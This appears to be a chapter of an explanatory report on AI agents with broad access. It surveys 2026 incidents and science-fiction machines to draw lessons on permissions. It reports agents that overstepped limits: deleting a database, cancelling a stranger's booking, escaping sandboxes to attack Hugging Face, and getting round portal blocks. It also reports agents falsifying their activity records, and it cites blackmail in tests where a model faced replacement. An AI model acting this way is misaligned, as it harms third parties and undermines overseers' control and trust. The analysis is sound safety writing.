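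The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access that let it delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company was automatically separating development databases from those behind live applications. With that separation, an agent working on a trial version can't touch live data even if it ignores its instructions completely.

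Lemkin restored the data himself, although the agent had told him the deletion couldn't be reversed. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described how to restore it, and doubts that the incident was much of a disaster. Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and the database belonged to an experiment he had put together quickly. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its behaviour may not describe what caused it. We therefore know little about why the agent deleted the database, but we do know that only an instruction protected it.

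### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had used an AI agent to book his gym classes. He used OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its user, and ran it on Anthropic's Claude. The agent soon told him that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether there was a way to move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, that this had worked, and that Andrew was now third.

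He asked the AI system to restore the person's booking, and it couldn't. It had treated the cancellation as a test, but the booking system was live, so the cancellation took effect.

Whether the agent went beyond its access depends on what counts as access. Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's booking. But the gym's software didn't check who was cancelling what, and IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the underlying system didn't enforce the booking limits shown on the website. Andrew had therefore always been able to cancel anyone's place. The agent discovered this while running an errand for him, but he and most of the gym's other members would probably never have found out on their own.

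The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice treating the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what its user meant. ASD repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because booking a gym class seems to be such a task. The worst Andrew might have expected was a wrong booking, but the loss fell on someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent.

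Legal responsibility is unclear too. IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked a question. Nobody has reported any charges. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that whoever authorised an agent's access should answer for what it does. That would make Andrew, rather than the company that wrote the booking software, responsible for a permission he didn't know he had.

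### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer from which the agent could install certain software but not otherwise use the internet. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found ways to contact each other and reach the internet, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets.

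These limits were technical barriers that OpenAI had tested. They failed because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), co-written by a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The other 500 didn't necessarily refuse, because the 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board at the time.

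The agents were trying to pass their test, and the ones that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident. Most of the agents had worked out the answer the automatic scorer required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers.

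Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One held back, then continued after another agent posted permission to go ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others left the board, writing that the activity was unethical. An agent's behaviour thus depended partly on what other agents had written to it, which a test of one agent working alone wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI ran this evaluation without the safeguards it gives customers' agents. In a later test, running the model with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a single evaluation, but it is a good reason not to use the incident to predict what a customer's agent will do.

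### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent had the more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026 it visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Academics use the portal for aggregated figures, and the agent's first request was routine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked its access to some information and that the agent found a way around the blocks. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

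The agent reached public and non-public files. According to OpenAI, the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, and the government plans to move its data to a better-protected one.

The agent was authorized to use the portal, so the only sign that it should stop was a refusal, which it treated as an obstacle. OpenAI later described this trade-off between persistence and staying within limits when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

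Accounts differ on how far such behaviour went. Marles said that OpenAI's visits to three other Australian websites, including one belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to be entirely normal. But AI Central, a newsletter, reports that Transluce, an independent AI oversight laboratory, found that OpenAI agents had tried to extract data from the institute. A newsletter's summary is weak evidence, though Marles was also speaking early in an investigation.

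### Internet access left on by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between that company and Anthropic. The models therefore didn't have to get past any barrier to reach it.

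Each agent's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Most of the time the models treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's system, and didn't stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
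- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though by then it had already broken in.

Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three accidents on different tasks aren't a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. That seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for the runs in which Opus 4.7 saw that the company was real and kept going.

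AI Central describes a similar disclosure by Google in September 2026. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that was also connected to the internet by mistake. In this case and one of Anthropic's, the evaluators had given a fictional target a name that matched a real company's website.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press one of the project's volunteers into approving the code. The volunteer refused, and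 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five. The other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These fractions are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single connected effort.

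The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The task was to attack a simulated network, so the agents were already behaving as attackers. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. It can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

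The faulty prompts don't explain everything, since some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American also reports that the agents stayed inside AISI's sandboxes and used the internet access they had. The case therefore resembles Replit's more than Hugging Face's. AISI granted broad access for the narrow purpose of downloading tools, and the agents used it for something else.

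### How long it took to notice

| Case | Time from the first harmful act to its discovery | How it came to light | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not reported | The agent told its user | Yes, the user restored the data |
| Gym booking | Almost none | The agent told its user | Not the agent; the member would have to rejoin the list |
| Hugging Face | Five days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Both companies' investigations | Partly: credentials can change, but nobody can recall copied data |
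| Medicare portal | At least a month for OpenAI, 12 weeks for the government | A review by OpenAI | No, but the files held little that was sensitive |
| Anthropic's tests | About three months or more for the earliest | A review by Anthropic | Partly: the malicious package was online for about an hour |
| AISI's tests | Three days at most | AISI's security monitoring | There was little to undo, and GitHub helped remove what the agents had left |

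The organisations whose systems were entered mostly didn't notice. Of the three that Claude entered, Anthropic had reached two when it published its account, and neither had detected anything. Australia's government learned of the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI notified it on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the delay in notification and asked why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries within the government as well.

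Owners found out soonest when the agent reported its own action, as in the Replit and gym cases, but they can't count on this. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own activity, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale falsification. A record that the agent can't alter is therefore the most reliable evidence of what it did.

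An alarm also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. But the people leading that response didn't know what the message board meant, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them, much as Knight Capital's staff overlooked warning emails.

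Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when, after its own investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have made a large difference in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but not in the gym case, where a single request did the harm.

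Some disclosures can't be put right even after someone notices. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from users on public websites, and that the company can't notify the people affected because it can no longer identify them.

### What incident reports leave out

Nobody publishes a report when an agent books a gym class without incident, so a collection of incidents can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Estimating the frequency also requires the number of uneventful runs, which only two of these disclosures give. Anthropic found six harmful runs in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500), and AISI found 10 in 122 (about 1 in 12). These rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, mostly because they come from different tests and cover different kinds of behaviour, and neither measures how often such behaviour occurs when agents work in an office.

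Undetected incidents are also missing from the record. Anthropic and OpenAI both began reviews because of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during its review. The cluster of cases from the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflects when companies started looking. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. More have followed, but nearly all come from organisations that test the most capable models under unusual conditions.

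Figures about breached companies have a similar weakness. AI Central cites an IBM report in which 92% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. This is weak evidence for such controls without the matching figure for organisations that hadn't suffered a breach. If 92% of those also lacked proper controls, the data would show no benefit from having them.

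Companies also write most of these reports about themselves. The main exception is METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes every important redaction. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It didn't check OpenAI's account or examine OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether a developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

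### What narrower permissions would have prevented

Replit's is the clearest case, since an agent developing an application doesn't need to delete live data and separate databases would have stopped it.

Narrower access would also have stopped most of what happened at AISI. The agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts, send files to strangers or propose changes to other people's software. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, and says it already used them in all its other tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

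In Anthropic's case, the agents should have had no internet access, and everyone involved thought they had none, so a stricter policy wouldn't have helped. Someone needed to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the agents started, just as the staff in the invoice example attempted overpayments to check that the bank refused them.

Andrew could have done more to protect himself than to protect the stranger on the waiting list. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* notes that OpenClaw needs access to all of a user's data and systems to work as a full personal assistant, and that some users have reported losing emails and whole collections of code. Keeping the agent away from his files would have protected Andrew from that kind of loss. But the agent could cancel other people's bookings because of a fault in the gym's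 software, which only the software's maker could fix. Andrew could still have required the agent to ask before changing anything, and he would probably have refused a plain request to remove somebody, since he tried to reverse the removal as soon as he found out.

The permission OpenAI should have withheld is less obvious in the Medicare case. An agent that researches public spending has to read public websites, and a list of approved sites would very likely have included a government statistics portal. According to AI Central, Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, so limiting it to reading might have helped. Reliable protection had to come from the portal, from someone watching the agent, or from a model that stops when a website denies it access.

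Nicolas Blank, chief technology officer of the consultancy NBConsult, told IT-Online that the Hugging Face incident was as much an identity and access incident as a technical one, since access controls determined where the agents could go once they had escaped their sandboxes. He recommends assuming that a capable agent will examine every route within its reach, and keeping production credentials away from experiments. His advice is sensible, and the agents did rely on credentials that other people had left exposed. But OpenAI had already denied the agents internet access and contact with each other, and they obtained both. Nobody can set permissions to account for an unknown flaw, although every service an agent can reach is another place where it might find one. OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to such a service so that the agents could install software. Installing the software in advance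 would have been less convenient, but it would have removed that route.

The impossible tasks were a separate problem that no permission would have fixed. OpenAI now says it is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to pass.

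## How fiction has treated machines given wide access

The agents in these incidents had access to websites, databases and other people's software, but writers and film-makers have imagined machines in charge of spacecraft, nuclear arsenals and the world economy. Their stories have probably influenced what many people expect of a powerful machine.

Each story also works as a thought experiment: it sets out what a machine can read and operate, why people trust it and whether they can take its access back, then follows one course of events. The table covers two films, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *WarGames* (1983); *Colossus*, a 1966 novel filmed in 1970; Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950); the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), with two rival machines; and Iain M. Banks's novels about a civilisation called the Culture (1987–2012).

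| Machine | What it can read | What it can operate | Why people trust it | Can they withdraw its access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL (*2001*) | The ship's instruments, the crew's conversations, secret orders | The whole ship, including life support | Its series has a perfect record | Yes, but only by hand, from inside the ship |
| Colossus | Military intelligence and communications | The American nuclear missiles | It has no emotions to cloud its judgment | No, by design |
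| WOPR (*WarGames*) | Warning data and its own simulations | Missile launches | It will launch when some officers wouldn't | Not during an alert |
| The Machines ("The Evitable Conflict") | The world's economic data | Nothing directly | Their makers built in a law against harming people | People can ignore their advice, but the Machines allow for that |
| The Machine (*Person of Interest*) | Almost every camera, call and email | Nothing, officially | Its maker limited what it can report | No, its maker sealed it |
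| Samaritan (*Person of Interest*) | The same | People and institutions, through its orders | Its backers think it would govern better than people do | Only by destroying it |
| The Minds (Culture novels) | Almost anything | Ships, weapons and whole artificial worlds | They have behaved well for thousands of years | Hardly, though people can leave |

### HAL's secret orders

In *2001*, which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a ship on its way to Jupiter. Three of the crew are in hibernation. HAL tells the other two, David Bowman and Frank Poole, that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. They examine the part and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The two men shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if the part keeps working. HAL reads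 their lips through the window. It then kills Poole while he is outside the ship, switches off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock and takes HAL's memory apart by hand.

The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Clarke's novel of the same year explains it. HAL's makers had designed it to give accurate information, and officials had then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. This conflict caused it to make errors. HAL took the men's plan to disconnect it as a threat to its life.

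The story attributes HAL's murders to contradictory orders. A real model given conflicting instructions is more likely to refuse one of them or do a poor job, although some models in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests did turn to blackmail when facing replacement. The danger in the story came mostly from letting one system run the life support, control the doors and watch the people who might want to switch it off. Separate life support, and an off switch the crew could reach without passing through HAL's doors, would have protected most of them whatever HAL's motives were.

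The crew had also tried to stop HAL from listening, but they didn't realize it could still see them and read their lips. The scene has become more plausible since 1968. In 2016, researchers from Oxford and DeepMind reported a program that lip-read television broadcasts more accurately than a professional did.

People trusted HAL because, as it tells an interviewer, no computer in its series had ever made a mistake. Even if this was true, those computers had presumably never had to deceive a crew.

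### Handing over the missiles

In *Colossus*, by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the American president gives a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles. In the film version, he assures the public that the computer feels no fear or hatred and so can't act in a fit of temper. Its builders have sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply, and nobody can get in to change it or turn it off.

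Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and the governments restore the link in time to stop only one missile. American engineers then try to disable the missiles secretly during maintenance, but Colossus notices. At the end, it announces that it will rule the world and promises an end to war and famine.

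The president has serious reasons for making the grant irrevocable. A threat deters an enemy better if nobody can withdraw it, and if a computer's owners can switch it off, spies might be able to as well. But this argument applies only if the machine does what its designers intended. If they have made a mistake, the same barriers keep them from correcting it. The owner of any system faces the same tradeoff when deciding how hard it should be to shut down, although few would give up the switch altogether.

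The plot also assumes that a machine built to prevent war would decide to take over. It might, since ruling everyone is one way to stop them fighting, but the story gives no reason to think this likely. The case against giving a machine access that can't be revoked holds even if a takeover is unlikely, because an ordinary software fault in Colossus would have been just as impossible to fix.

*WarGames*, directed by John Badham, begins with officers in a missile silo receiving an order to launch. One of them won't turn his key. The order was a test, and 22% of the missile commanders failed it. John McKittrick, an engineer, argues for replacing them with a computer called the WOPR, because the country can't rely on men who won't turn their keys when the computers tell them to. An official corrects him, saying that the president is the one who tells them to.

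The test measured how often officers refused a valid order, but not how often they would have stopped an invalid one. The computer never refuses, so using it eliminates the useful refusals along with the unwanted ones.

The president still has to approve a launch, but he would rely on warnings that pass through the same computer. While looking for unreleased games, a teenager called David Lightman dials into the WOPR and guesses a password its designer left behind. He starts a game of nuclear war, and the computer puts a simulated Soviet attack on the military's screens. The generals are close to retaliating when the designer persuades them that such an attack would make no sense. Less than four months after the film came out, Stanislav Petrov rejected a false warning for a similar reason.

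The computer then tries to find the launch codes and fire the missiles. Nobody dares unplug it, because that would trigger the same automatic launch as the destruction of headquarters. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It applies the lesson to nuclear war and stops trying to launch.

This last step is the least convincing. Nothing about how access was arranged made the computer likely to draw the right lesson from a children's game, so the world survives by luck. The forgotten password and the outside telephone line are much more realistic, and are the same kind of fault as the credentials that OpenAI's agents found and used in July 2026.

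### Machines that only give answers

In "The Evitable Conflict", each of the world's four regions has a Machine that calculates what every industry should produce. The Machines can't operate anything, but people follow their advice because it works. Then small errors appear, such as too much steel and a canal behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the Machines' opponents are disobeying them to make them look bad.

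The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the errors must be deliberate, because the Machines expect disobedience and allow for it. Each error has slightly reduced the influence of someone who opposes them. Every robot in Asimov's stories obeys a law against harming people, and she believes the Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole. They protect themselves because humanity now depends on them, and they don't explain this because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

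The happy ending depends on the law working as intended. If the Machines had a slightly different aim, the same events would amount to a secret seizure of power. Byerley mentions that the Machines were developed in ten steps, with each computer helping to design a more complicated one, and that people can no longer check their work. So he can't tell which situation he is in. Today's developers can't build such a law into a language model, and can only train it towards good behaviour and test the result.

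The other half of the story is more plausible. An adviser whose advice people nearly always follow has control, as with the oracle discussed earlier. If the adviser can also predict when people will disobey, it can steer them anyway. Asimov's Machines also leave almost no evidence. Each error looks like ordinary inefficiency, and only someone comparing all four regions would see that the losses fell on the same group of people.

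In *Person of Interest*, created by Jonathan Nolan, a programmer called Harold Finch builds a surveillance system for the American government after the attacks of September 2001. The Machine reads almost everything, but it gives its users only the Social Security number of someone who is about to be involved in serious violence. It doesn't indicate whether that person will be the victim or the culprit, so people have to investigate before they act.

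This design protects privacy well. A nine-digit number has at most a billion values, or about 30 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 29.9), while a page of 2,000 characters normally takes up 16,000 bits. Officials therefore can't use the Machine to browse anyone's messages. But 30 bits are enough to single out any person in the country, so the Machine would have great power if investigators arrested whoever it identified without investigating first.

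Finch also makes the Machine erase its memory every night. In the 2013 episode "Zero Day", he learns that it has set up a company under a false name and hired staff to type its memories back in each day from printed pages. It could do this because it had ways to affect the world besides its official channel, including money and people willing to work for an employer they had never met. The episode illustrates effective authority, because Finch had limited what the Machine could tell the government but not everything it could cause to happen.

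In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan reads the same information as its rival, the Machine, but without the restrictions that Finch placed on the Machine when he built it. Samaritan gives orders to agents, has people killed and rigs an election. Finch had also spent years teaching the Machine to value human life, and nobody did this for Samaritan. We therefore can't tell from the story whether the restrictions or the teaching mattered more, although the series encourages viewers to credit the restrictions.

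*Person of Interest* does consider the harm that restricting the Machine might cause. In a 2014 episode, the Machine names a congressman whose support will give Samaritan access to the government's surveillance. Finch's team come to suspect that the Machine wants them to kill him, and they refuse. The decision stays with people, as Finch intended, and the result is disastrous for the team. A viewer can admire the refusal while recognizing that the writers chose what followed from it.

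### The Culture

In Banks's novels, machines have almost complete control and people live very well. Machines called Minds, which are vastly more intelligent than humans, run spaceships and artificial worlds that house billions of people. Everyone has what they need without having to work.

The Minds can read people's thoughts, but they consider this a serious violation. In *Excession* (1996), one ship does it anyway and the others shun it. Only custom prevents the practice, and the custom survives because there are many Minds with different characters who care what the others think. Even in the novels, this check is imperfect. In the same book, a group of Minds secretly helps provoke a war against a cruel species they believe someone ought to stop.

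In the Culture novels, Banks assumes that the Minds like people and will go on liking them. He is entitled to assume this in fiction, but the novels don't include a way to check it before handing over control. Having many machines monitor each other is a more practical idea, but it works only if the machines are really different, and copies of one model are not.

The Culture is still a useful contrast to the other stories. If machines could be trusted this far, strict limits on their access would deprive people of a great deal. The Culture also raises the question of whether people should be content with a good life they have no power to change, and safety tests can't answer that.

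### What a story can prove

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to using stories as evidence. He complains that people respond to the subject by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though these were real examples. They don't believe the films are true, but they treat them like history from another planet, asking whether AI "led to" nuclear war last time.

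He also argues that authors choose events because they are interesting. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that films never show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, which might be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots but would be dull to watch. The same bias affects stories about access, which rarely feature routine errors such as a clerk approving a few wrong payments every week.

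Stories also have to be specific. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or give three possible outcomes with probabilities, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Each detail makes the story more vivid and less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent assumptions, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Yudkowsky argues that someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has already picked one possibility from an enormous number, with almost no evidence for singling it out. The discussion then turns to who would win the war and neglects questions such as how many kinds of AI people could build.

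*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, discusses a complaint that certain futurists, including Yudkowsky, dismiss science fiction as an "irrational" way to reason about the future. But Yudkowsky does accept that an author's choices are weak evidence of what the author expects. If a knowledgeable novelist depicts brain implants as disappointing, and the plot didn't require it, that is some evidence that the novelist expects them to be.

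His argument doesn't rule out using stories as counterexamples. Someone who says that a machine that only gives advice *can't* do harm, or that people can *always* switch a machine off, is making a claim about every possible case. One coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is unlikely or has never happened. "The Evitable Conflict" is a counterexample to the first claim, and *WarGames* is one to the second. Neither story gives any reason to expect such an outcome in a given year.

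A story works as a counterexample only if its events are possible, and they need checking because good writing can hide an impossible step. In these stories, the most plausible steps are mostly about access, such as a door with only one controller or a warning system that supplies information to the person who is supposed to check it. The doubtful steps are mostly about the motives a story gives its machine. A reader can therefore take the access problems seriously without accepting those motives.

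### Reagan and *WarGames*

One of these films had a documented effect on government policy. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The following week he described the plot to a meeting of officials and asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

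The question prompted a review that led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed in September 1984. The directive set policy for protecting government computers and communications, and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Congress thought the agency had too much influence over civilian computers, and in 1987 it passed a law making the National Bureau of Standards responsible for most of them.

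The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about break-ins since 1967. Ware told them that the plot was plausible, because officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a telephone line open to military computers. The film brought Ware's warning to a president who might never have read his papers, but it was not itself the evidence for this policy. The directive dealt with the break-in, which Ware could vouch for, and not with a computer that takes charge of the missiles.

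This is a good outcome for a film, but it is also the case people remember. Films that alarmed officials about something unrealistic would be harder to trace, and Kaplan's account can't show how common they are.

### What the public expects

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who were then researchers at Cambridge, looked for patterns across about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they sorted the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

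- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their humanity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming useless.
- They hope machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will no longer need each other.
- They hope for power over their enemies, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

Cave and Dihal argue that the difference between each hope and its fear is largely whether people feel in control. *Colossus* closely illustrates the last pair, since the weapon meant to protect the Americans ends up ruling them.

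They and Kate Coughlan also surveyed a representative sample of more than 1,000 people in the UK about these eight ideas. Only two, an easier life and a longer life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents felt they had no influence over how AI developed.

The survey shows that public worries resemble the stories, but not that the stories caused them. Writers may be expressing fears that people already have, and many people have good reasons to worry about their jobs without having read any science fiction. Confusing AI with robots still matters for decisions about access, because someone watching for a robot may not think of an email assistant as a machine that can do harm.

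### Stories in training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include many stories about machines that turn against people. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could cause the behavior they describe.

In May 2026 Anthropic suggested that something like this had happened in its blackmail tests. Press accounts stated this confidently. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) says the company traced the behaviour to science fiction, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes it blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

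The technical report is more careful and attributes the misbehavior mostly to the gaps in safety training described earlier. Anthropic thinks that when a model meets a situation the training didn't cover, it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave. It "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In one test that supports this explanation, the AI misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. This should interest companies that put their own brand name on a model, although the test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

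The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that behave well, without any mention of blackmail. Training a model on such stories and on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed the AI's inner life, including how it set boundaries and dealt with self-criticism, but the researchers don't know whether that was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

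This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that frightening fiction caused the problem, because nobody removed the frightening stories to see what happened.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of characters such as HAL. For others, they added invented documents about AIs behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the text. They then tested whether each model chose a good or a bad action in thousands of situations, before and after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

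| What the model read about AI | Bad choices before further training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 34% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary text, plus bad AIs throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary text, plus bad AIs in the last tenth only | 67% | 42% |
| Ordinary text, plus good AIs throughout | 9% | 9% |

(The right-hand column is for models that were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

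The results support the idea that the text about AI a model is trained on affects how it behaves. But including text about bad AIs from the start of training made the finished assistant better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like. Adding good examples also helped far more than removing bad ones, so developers don't need to exclude stories like *2001* from the training data.

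These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news and research about AI, and the added documents included articles and textbook chapters as well as stories. When Tice and colleagues tested fiction by itself, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well than the documents written for the purpose. They suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply a lesson from a story to a decision about deceiving their developers. The models were far weaker than current ones and only answered multiple-choice questions, so the results provide little evidence of how an agent with real access would behave.

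Stories without AI characters can also influence how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of these, someone insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model did the same in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user was rude. It never did so when the user was polite, so a developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed this behavior.

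The model also copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, the researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The trained model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The researchers think a model copies characters who resemble it.

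If this also applies to the text that models first learn from, which nobody has tested, the Terminator may be a fairly harmless influence. HAL would be more worrying, because it is polite and competent, seems to care about the mission, and turns on the crew only when they plan to disconnect it.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. That was surely true of *Colossus* in 1966. It is less certain now because, as Finn (2026) points out in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, models are built to predict how a story continues, and people have written thousands of frightening stories about AI for them to learn from.

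## Deciding how much access to grant

A story can show that an arrangement might go wrong, but a company still has to decide whether its invoice assistant may pay suppliers while nobody is watching. One common view is that access should follow trust:

1. An agent's access does harm only if the agent misbehaves, whether by mistake, because someone has hijacked it, or because it has aims its owner doesn't share.
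2. Records of use, tests and outside evaluations show how likely misbehaviour is on a given task.
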